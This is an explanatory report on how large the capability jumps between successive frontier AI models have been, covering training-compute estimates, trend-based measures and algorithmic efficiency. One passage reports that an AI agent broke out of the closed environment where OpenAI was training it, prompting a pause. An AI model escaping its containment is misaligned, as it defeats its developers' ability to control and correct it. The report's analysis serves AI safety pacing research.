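# How large the capability jumps between successive frontier AI models have been, from GPT-2 to late 2026

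## What a model generation is and how a jump can be measured

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build such models. Each company trains a model, releases it, and later trains a stronger one. OpenAI's line began to draw wide notice with GPT-2 in 2019 and had reached GPT-6.2 Astra by late 2026, with many smaller releases in between. A capability jump is the measured difference between two successive models. Its size depends on which two models one compares and what one measures, so several answers are defensible.

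The size of the jumps matters for safety because developers find out how their models behave mostly by studying them. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* states explicitly that the company does not assume theory alone can reveal every problem in advance, so it relies on experience with systems in real use. But what a developer learns from one model, such as which safeguards hold and which tests catch bad behaviour, guides work on the next only if the two are similar. After a very large step, those lessons are less reliable. The new model may also be the first to reach some dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems, with no weaker model in between to give a partial warning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, argues that AI has already gone through several sudden changes, and that many present trends in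 how AI systems behave would reverse at high enough capability. If so, even a small step can cross a point where behaviour changes suddenly, though a developer who takes small steps will at least know roughly where that point lies.

### How developers make a frontier model

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large collection of text and learns to predict the next piece of it, usually a word or part of a word. After each batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the pieces that actually came next more probable. Grammar, facts and programming all help with prediction, so the model learns them too. Researchers track this stage with the pretraining loss, the average prediction error on text kept out of training, where lower is better.

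Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards good answers or completed work. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful, honest and harmless assistants.

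A developer can get a large jump from post-training alone. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same pretraining loss. On an index that combines many standard tests, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149, and Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that with pretraining quality held fixed, the index scores of open-weight models still rose about half as fast as the best open scores overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this figure carries over to the leading companies' closed models. Either way, a measure that covers only pretraining will miss part of the jump.

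The amount of arithmetic done in training, or training compute, is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one operation, such as a multiplication, on two decimal numbers. People write the totals as powers of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A chip performing a million billion operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to do that many, so developers run many thousands of chips at once. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so going from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP is an increase of two orders of magnitude, or a hundredfold. A model's compute multiple is its training compute divided by that of its predecessor.

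Recent models make it hard to measure a jump by how many times more compute the new model took to train. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, disclosed this in December, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

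### Which two models to compare

A model generation is a flagship model that its developer releases under a new name, such as GPT-3, GPT-4 or GPT-5. The developer chooses the name, and no rule sets how much better a model must be to get a new number. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4o (and a smaller version of it), o1, o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), an article on the GPT-5 launch, presents these releases as part of an industry-wide slowdown from giant leaps to incremental gains.

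The slowdown mostly disappears, though, in comparisons between named generations. The research group Epoch AI compared models by time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-5's time horizon was 25 times GPT-4's, and GPT-4's was 36 times GPT-3's. Epoch AI judged both improvements consistent with the long-term trend.

Comparing each release with the one before it can show large jumps between models whose names differ only slightly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, figures that Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, uses to question how people read such measurements. But the developer controls the size of these jumps by choosing when to release. Lewis, writing about rankings of models, imagines a company with a much stronger unreleased model, which it could launch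 in one go or reach through a hundred slightly improved versions. The record would show one enormous jump in the first case and a hundred tiny ones in the second, even though the same model existed on the same day in both.

The remaining option is to compare a new model with the best earlier model from any developer. By this measure, GPT-5 looks like a modest jump. Wildeford's review, *GPT-5*, put the model roughly level with Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok on a set of PhD-level science questions, behind Grok 4 on a test of abstract puzzles, and in line with the existing trend on advanced mathematics. GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4 but close to the best models already available.

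Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, raised the same issue. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz relays an analysis by the writer Ramez Naam. Naam argues that Mythos breaks the trend line of Anthropic's own models but does not speed up the trend across all developers, and that Claude models went from well behind OpenAI's to narrowly ahead. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputes that the analysis is meaningful, so it is better treated as an illustration than as a finding.

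The right comparison depends on the question. To learn which abilities are new to the world, a reader should look at the best model from any developer. Whether a company's study of its last model prepared it for the next should be judged from that company's own sequence of models, because its staff can examine them far more closely than a rival's. The sequence should include models the company trained but never released. Anthropic's published charts include three such models, from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心, and a comparison based only on release dates would miss them.

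### Converting a jump into months

FLOP, index points and minutes of work have no common unit. One way round this is to ask how long the earlier trend would have taken to cover the same distance:

months of trend = jump ÷ earlier yearly rate × 12

Suppose an index has been rising 14 points a year and a new model scores 7 points above its predecessor. The jump is then equal to six months of trend. If the new model arrives two months after its predecessor, it is four months ahead of trend. If it arrives eight months after, it is two months behind, although the jump is still six months.

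The method comes from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a guide to finding sudden leaps in the history of technology. In its worked example, a technology has been improving by two units a year, and its last record, set five years ago, was 600. A new development reaches 800, which would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate. Since only five years have passed, the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts called a leap substantial only if it was ten years or more. Frontier models have too short a history for that threshold, so this report measures their jumps in months.

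Both the size of a jump and its distance ahead of trend are useful, because a jump can be large on one measure and small on the other. Under AI Impacts' rules, a century without progress followed by a century's worth of progress all at once does not count as a discontinuity. That makes sense for a forecaster, who wants to know whether the old trend still holds. It is much less reassuring to the people who have to make the new technology safe, because everything they know comes from a version a hundred years of progress behind it.

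When a measure grows exponentially, jumps in it have to be counted in doublings or orders of magnitude. In Epoch AI's figures, the 36-fold gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is about 5.2 doublings over 33 months, or roughly 1.9 doublings a year. The 25-fold gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 4.6 doublings, which would take some 30 months at that rate. It took 29, so the step was very large but almost exactly on trend. At the same rate, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 equals about eight months of progress, or fewer if one uses a faster recent rate.

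The choice of earlier rate can affect the measured size of a jump more than any other choice. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A new model that lowered the loss by 0.078 would represent more than 42 months of progress at the older rate but six at the newer one. AI Impacts generally kept the old rate after a single surprising result and adopted a faster one only after two in a row. That seems a sensible default, but it is a judgement call, and a figure in months of trend means little unless the rate is stated.

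The figures also have wide error bars. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend on an index of hacking tests, with a 90% interval from three months to 13. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval from one to five. Mythos was therefore probably further ahead of trend, but the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain. The gap also depends on which version of Mythos is tested, because an early version from partway through training was very close to GPT-5.5.

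Lewis's more basic objection is that no existing scale measures AI capability in equal units. If the minutes in the time horizon were a direct measure of ability, the step from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be bigger than all the progress from zero to Opus 4.5, which few people would accept. Converting a jump into the months it would have taken on the old trend helps somewhat, because time has a natural unit. But projecting that trend forward still assumes that progress follows a straight line on the chosen scale, and the scale itself can shift. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best index score of any developer grew almost twice as fast over the most recent two years of its data as over the two before, with the change in April 2024. Lewis suspects that some of this speedup comes from new tests that happened to suit the new models.

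### Two hypotheses about the record

On one account, developers take modest steps and pause to study each model before building a stronger one, and they have described something like this as their intention. In *Our principles*, OpenAI anticipates periods when it will need to solve serious safety problems with governments and other developers before going further. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders proposed in November 2026 that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. They also said that OpenAI had temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September because an AI agent had broken out of the closed environment where the company was training it.

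The rival account is that developers make the largest jump they can afford, release the result when competition or sales call for it, and fit their safety studies into whatever time is left. The two accounts lead to different predictions. The numbers below are rough dividing lines, since nobody has set official ones.

| | Modest steps with pauses for study | Large leaps timed by commercial releases |
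|---|---|---|
| Compute multiple | Two or three, seldom near ten | Often ten or more |
| Jump in months of trend | A few months | A year or more, sometimes far ahead of trend |
| Time spent on study | Long enough to finish the tests, and longer after a big jump or a worrying result | Short whatever the size of the jump, with releases bunched around those of rivals |

The compute row is the weakest of the three tests because post-training and better methods can now produce much of a jump, so a small compute multiple is consistent with either account.

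The two accounts don't cover every possibility. A developer could release a model every two months, each advancing by two months of trend, so that the jumps are modest but there is no pause between them. Another might make one very large jump and then study the result for a year.

A pause in training can even lead to a large jump afterwards. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider what would happen if companies stopped training models beyond a certain pretraining loss but kept looking for better training methods. The unused methods would accumulate, and a company that later resumed could catch up very quickly, perhaps to near the original trend. To keep the step after a pause modest, a developer would also have to slow its research on methods.

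## Training compute from GPT-2 to the models of 2026

OpenAI published GPT-3's size and the amount of text it was trained on, which is enough to work out its training compute. It has published neither figure for GPT-4 or its later flagships, and Anthropic and Google have disclosed about as little. Almost every compute multiple since 2020 therefore depends on an outside estimate, usually from Epoch AI, and some of those estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten.

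### How outsiders estimate training compute

If a developer does publish a model's size and the length of its training text, the estimate takes one line:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's internal numbers, and a token is one piece of text. To make a prediction, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, which makes two operations. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, so:

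6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B provides a check on the formula because Meta published both the inputs and the compute. According to *Compute-intensive models*, a table from Epoch AI's database, 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure in Meta's paper. For sparse models, which send each token through only part of the network, only the parameters that a token passes through count, so an outsider who knows just the total can overestimate the compute several times over.

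The other direct method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × running time × peak speed of a chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is well below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from one another. Nvidia reported 41% to 42% for its Nemotron-4 340B model.

Epoch AI used the hardware method to estimate GPT-4's training compute. Its database lists 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the AI news site Transformer, cites leaked data that put the run at 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do about 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second, so 25,000 of them running at full speed for 95 days would do 6.4 × 10^25 operations. At about one third utilisation, the total is 2.1 × 10^25, which is Epoch AI's central estimate, with a 90% interval of 0.8 to 4.4 × 10^25.

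For many models, outsiders know neither the size nor the hardware, so Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it uses models with known compute to fit an S-shaped curve relating compute to score. It then finds the compute that matches the new model's score on each curve and takes the median. To test the method, Epoch AI hid the true compute of several models in turn and estimated it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. One of the large errors was for DeepSeek-V2, which took 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train but was estimated at 4.6 × 10^24.

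This method can't separate the effect of a big training run on a model's scores from the effect of clever training. It will overestimate compute for a developer with unusually good methods, and the error should grow as everyone's methods improve. To limit this error, Epoch AI fitted the curves only to relatively efficient models and declined to use them for reasoning models such as o1 or for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the others. Compute figures inferred from scores also can't serve as evidence that more compute produces better scores, because the reasoning would be circular.

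Developers' remarks about cost or relative size sometimes help in estimating training compute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train", and Epoch AI used similar comments about Claude 3.7 Sonnet to estimate its training compute at 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI said that Grok 3 took about 15 times as much compute as Grok 2.

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives each compute figure a confidence label. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within 10 and "speculative" within 30. A multiple calculated from two of these figures is less certain than either one. Suppose two models used the same compute, and the benchmark method, which is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, underestimates the older model and overestimates the newer one by that factor. The newer model would then appear to have used 4.8 times as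 much compute. When both figures come from benchmark scores, outsiders cannot reliably tell a threefold increase from no increase.

### The estimates and the multiples

The table compares each model with the one above it from the same developer. The precision labels come from Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which uses a simpler scale than Epoch's main database.

| Model | Released | Estimated FLOP | Confidence and basis | Multiple over predecessor |
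|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | about 10^21 | Rough | – |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | Good: published size and text | about 300 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low precision: hardware | about 70 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25, or 1 to 6 × 10^26 | Low precision: benchmarks for the lower figure, hardware for the higher | 3, or 6 to 27 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Less than GPT-4.5 | Very likely, but no figure | Below 1 |
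| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 | Low precision: benchmarks | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Low precision: benchmarks | 2.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | Low precision: cost | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | 4.5 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | Below 10^26 | Anthropic's statement | Unknown |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Low precision: benchmarks and hardware | – |
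| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 | Low precision: benchmarks | 0.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro | Early 2025 | Probably above 10^25 | Speculative, no figure | Unknown |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10^25 | High precision: company statements | – |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision: hardware and company statements | 16 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | No label | 1.1 |

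OpenAI's first two steps, from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, stand out. The GPT-2 figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, based on a remark in Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would equal a million GPT-2 runs, so the increase to GPT-3 could easily be 150-fold or 600-fold. The increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is better established, though Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4 allows anything from 26-fold to 140-fold.

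Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute differ widely. The lower one, based on benchmark scores, makes the step 3x. Epoch AI also estimates that training used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 peaks at about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second, so at 40% utilisation these ranges give 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The hardware figures deserve more weight because Epoch AI says it has better evidence about the cluster and duration than about the FLOP total. GPT-4.5's scores also disappointed many people, so inferring compute from them will give too low a figure. A step of roughly 10x seems a fair guess.

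After GPT-4, most new models used at most ten times the training compute of their predecessors, and several used less. This was partly because developers began releasing mid-sized models as their best. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both belonged to a smaller size class than the flagship before them. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Reasoning models are an extreme case. Epoch AI assumed that the additional compute used to train OpenAI's o-series, which was built on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, was only 1% to 30% of what the underlying models used.

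xAI is the exception. Grok-3 took about 16 times the compute of Grok-2 and came out six months later. Frontier language models have grown about fivefold a year in training compute since 2020, according to Epoch AI, so this one step covered some 20 months of trend. It is the clearest large leap in compute since GPT-4, and it bought surprisingly little. Transformer reports that Grok 4, at a similar scale, did not seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, and that some observers blame xAI's weaker methods.

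### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Before GPT-5, OpenAI had multiplied its training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number generation. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed roughly 10^27 FLOP.

Epoch AI explains that until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Then researchers developed the techniques behind reasoning models, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. It also required far less additional compute. If a developer used 100 units for pretraining and one for post-training, tripling post-training would add two units, while tripling pretraining would add 200.

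Epoch AI also estimated that the new techniques let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training now needs $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold figure is rough because it rests on limited data and varies with the benchmark, but even half that saving would have given developers a strong incentive to use the techniques.

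This explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller run, but not why it didn't apply the same techniques to GPT-4.5 and get something better still. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI ran out of time. Post-training at a new scale takes a lot of experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a big model. It also takes many good tasks and a lot of good data, which people have to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch AI suspects that GPT-4.5 was an attempt at GPT-5. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

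Chips were also a constraint. You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 of them at the start of 2025 and that a 10^27 run would need at least 200,000, probably more, for months. By one estimate, 44% of the company's compute went to inference (running finished models for users), and the rest had to cover experiments as well as training. A run of that size would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which You called "pretty irresponsible". A smaller model is also cheaper to run for users, but Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and then used it to teach a small one.

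Epoch AI inferred this from outside OpenAI and qualifies its account with "likely" throughout. If its account is right, GPT-5 fits neither hypothesis neatly. The compute step was small, as the modest-steps hypothesis predicts, but the reason was that a commercial deadline left OpenAI no time for a bigger one.

Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could scale up post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at a hundredth of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, and further increases would then substantially raise total training compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would need much more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. That prediction is hard to check. Epoch AI's summary of its main findings, which links to polling data from July 2026, still lists Grok 4 as the largest known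 training run.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Sam McCandlish provided one of the few solid facts about compute in 2026. He wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models, and gave a limit of 10^26 FLOP for most of the "Claude models we released this year". Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* attributes the same claim to Kaplan's article on pretraining loss. The total covers both pretraining and post-training, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

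Anthropic gave no figure for any single model, and "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter who replied to backslashN, thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could well be above 10^26, and that Claude Opus 5.5 probably is too. If so, the models below 10^26 include Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and perhaps Opus 5.

The statement casts doubt on the figure for Claude Opus 4, though it contradicts no row of the table directly, since none of Epoch AI's figures there is for a 2026 model. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, yet most of the Claude models of the following year took less than 10^26. Either the estimate was too high, or Anthropic's later models were more capable than Opus 4 despite taking less compute. An overestimate is plausible, since Epoch AI's own range for Opus 4 went down to 5 × 10^25.

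The statement also implies a limit on how far Anthropic has scaled up. If Claude 3 Opus took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in early 2024, most of the 2026 models took at most about six times as much. At the general trend of fivefold growth a year, the multiple would have been nearly twenty by January 2026 and higher after that. Epoch AI's projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 now looks high, at least for Anthropic's share.

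Nesov's own revision gives an idea of how far off a careful outsider can be. He had guessed that the Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. That corresponds to 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens of training text for each one:

6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (120 × 6.5 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

After the disclosure, he revised his estimate to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or roughly 7 × 10^25 FLOP. These modest changes to two inputs cut the total by a factor of four, which is about the size of the steps people want to measure.

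Some of that gap comes from the number format. Nesov's earlier figure counted operations on 8-bit numbers, and he now thinks Anthropic probably used 16-bit ones. Chips such as the H100 do 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and on Nvidia's newer Rubin chips the ratio is 4.4. Two developers could train on the same chips for the same number of days and publish FLOP totals that differ by a factor of two to four.

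It is also getting harder to say where a training run begins. Nesov suspects that both OpenAI and Anthropic keep pretraining an existing model and release later versions of it, and that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more pretraining. If so, the compute of Fable 5.2 should presumably include the run that produced Fable 5, and the total may be only slightly more than Fable 5's. Epoch AI raises a similar question about small models trained on text written by a large one. Amodei has said that no larger model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but other developers have seldom been so explicit.

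There are only guesses about the training compute of Anthropic's largest models. Nesov uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5 as a working assumption, and guesses about 1.5 × 10^27 for a larger model whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed to January 2027. Those numbers imply a four- or fivefold increase from the Opus 4 series to Fable 5, and another from Fable 5 to its successor. Nesov's guesses are consistent with the disclosure, but they were revised within days.

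Kaplan concludes, according to 机器之心, that better methods now account for so much of the gain in capability that total training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. Kaplan thinks a developer that put no limits on its research could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. This matters legally because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP to decide which models count as frontier models. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP.

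### The final run and the rest of a company's compute

Every figure so far is for the final training run, which produces the released model. Developers use far more compute than that because they also run trial versions to reduce the risk of an expensive failure, test new methods, generate training data, and train models they never release.

Epoch AI put OpenAI's research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024, based on reports of $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research that the company spread over several years. The reported figures came from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection. GPT-4.5 was the largest training run of the period. Multiplying Epoch AI's ranges for chips, days and hourly price gives a cost of $130 million to $1.2 billion, so even the high end is less than a quarter of the year's research and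 development total.

Total development compute and final-run compute can also move in opposite directions. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. So GPT-5, including all the experiments, probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, although its final run was smaller.

Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. At $2 an hour for an H100 and 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, or about 1.4% of that quarter's spending. Much of the rest goes on serving customers, so the run would be a larger share of research compute, but a final run of this size is clearly a small part of what Anthropic could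 afford.

This changes how strongly a small compute multiple suggests restraint. In 2025 OpenAI could hardly have made a 10^27 FLOP training run without giving up something important. A company that spends $10 billion a quarter could pay for such a run, which would cost roughly $1.4 billion by the same arithmetic, if it had enough chips in one place. A developer that has increased compute in several small steps may therefore be able to increase it tenfold next, and its past final training runs would give little warning.

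Figures on how a company divides its compute would help more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publicly track this division, along with how much of their research is done by AI and how well people oversee the AI's actions.

### How small steps add up

Steps of 3x to 5x look small next to the 70x between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but three steps of 4x multiply to 64x, nearly the same increase. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a 3x step equals about eight months of growth, a 4x step about ten and a 5x step twelve. Transformer similarly notes that a fivefold annual increase in chips is enough for a hundredfold larger model every three years.

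If the estimates in the table are right, training compute changed by 2.2x, 0.9x and 4.5x in the three steps from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4. That is a total increase of about 9x in under 15 months, slightly faster than the fivefold-a-year trend. The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was far bigger, but it took 33 months, which works out at about 4.6x a year. Measured by annual growth, the two periods differ mainly in how many models were released. The Claude total depends heavily on the estimate for Opus 4, however. At the low end of Epoch AI's range, it is only 3x.

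Small steps are a reasonable concern because a safety team that compares each model only with its immediate predecessor can find little change every time, even when the latest model differs greatly from the last one examined thoroughly. Periodic comparisons with a fixed older model would catch this.

Small steps can still be useful when the total increase in compute is large. Three 4x steps give a developer two intermediate models to study that a single 64x jump does not, though this helps only if the releases are far enough apart to leave time to study them.

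Small increases in training compute can also accompany large gains in capability. Most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used no more than three times its compute, yet GPT-5 could complete tasks 25 times as long as GPT-4 could. If capability depended only on compute, the improvement over that period would have been modest.

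## Effective compute: the gains from better methods

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, but it scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. In the years between the two models, researchers found better network designs, training text and training methods. These improvements let developers reach the same result with less compute, so the increase in training compute alone usually understates the improvement in capability from one model to the next.

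Effective compute corrects for this:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

The efficiency gain is the compute that older methods need for a given result divided by the compute that newer methods need. If the old methods need 4 × 10^24 FLOP and the new ones need 10^24, the gain is 4, and a developer that uses 10^25 FLOP with the new methods has an effective compute of 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

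### The historical estimate

In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues published a figure in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that much later work relies on. They gathered test results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, of which about 231 had enough detail to use. The tests measured how well each model predicted held-out text, mostly from Wikipedia and newspapers.

They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the length of its training text:

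L = A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. They then replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the model's publication date. If a 2022 model predicts text better than a 2015 model of the same size trained on the same amount of text would, they attribute the difference to better methods. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so the growth rates of effective size and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

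Ho and colleagues fitted about 90 versions of this formula and tested each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss. In their preferred version, better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given loss every 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. Their headline result, which pools the versions, is a halving about every eight months, or a gain of about 2.8x a year, with an interval of two to 22 months for the halving time.

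At that pace, methods would have improved 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. Physical compute grew about a millionfold, so on this estimate it contributed more to progress than methods did. The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation, and Ho and colleagues point out that no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), which Ho also wrote, collects the newer estimates, most of which are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which measured capability by benchmarks rather than loss, gives a main estimate of 6x a year, with intervals from 2x to 50x across model families. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates 3x, with an interval from 2x to 40x. Ho's own guess is about 10x a year including post-training, with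 an 80% interval from 2x to 50x.

The highest figures come from a simpler method. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes a capability level, tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach it, and fits a line to the decline. Repeating this at several levels gives 16x to 60x a year. A commenter on the LessWrong post of the same title objected that a few wasteful models, mainly Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drive the result. xAI and Meta used a lot of compute to make up for weaker methods, so almost any later model that matches theirs looks like a breakthrough. The objection seems right for measuring capability jumps, where the useful comparison is with the most efficient earlier model. The line-fitting method can also produce nonsense. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of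 the compute, which extrapolates to a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, a year.

Some lower estimates appear to agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the eight-month halving alongside Amodei's guess of 4x a year and an estimate of 3x from a study of AI prices. But the price study tracked the cost of running models, whereas Ho and colleagues tracked the compute needed to train them, so its agreement is weak support. The statistical estimates share a problem too. Ho acknowledges that one of his models assumed every developer had equally good methods at any given date, and that the true growth rate could therefore be up to nine times slower.

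### GPT-3 to GPT-4, adjusted

OpenAI used about 70 times as much compute to train GPT-4 as to train GPT-3, which came out 33 months earlier. The table shows the efficiency gains that several published rates would produce over those 33 months.

| Efficiency rate | Gain per year | Gain over 33 months | Effective multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end (halving in 22 months) | 1.5x | 2.8x | 200x |
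| Ho and colleagues, headline (8 months) | 2.8x | 17x | 1,200x |
| Ho and colleagues, preferred version (6.1 months) | 3.9x | 43x | 3,000x |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main estimate | 6x | 140x | 9,700x |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10x | 560x | 39,000x |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end (2 months) | 64x | 93,000x | 6.5 million x |

The uncertainty about GPT-4's raw compute matters much less than the uncertainty about the efficiency rate. With the headline efficiency rate, Epoch AI's interval of 26x to 140x for the raw compute multiple gives an effective multiple between 450x and 2,400x, a fivefold spread. The choice of efficiency rate changes the effective multiple by a factor of more than 30,000.

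The fast end of Ho and colleagues' range can't be right, because it implies that by March 2023 a developer could have matched GPT-3 with about 3.4 × 10^18 FLOP, which is less than two and a half hours of work for a single H100 chip. They are sceptical of it too. Ho's 10x includes the post-training of recent years, so it probably overstates the gains of 2020 to 2023. A gain of several hundred to several thousand times is a reasonable estimate, but no single figure in that range is a measurement.

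Adjusting for better methods matters more for recent steps, where raw compute barely changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used an estimated 0.9 times the training compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released eight months earlier. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every eight months, its effective compute was 1.8 times that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If they make training 10 times more efficient each year, it was 4.2 times.

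### Gains that depend on scale

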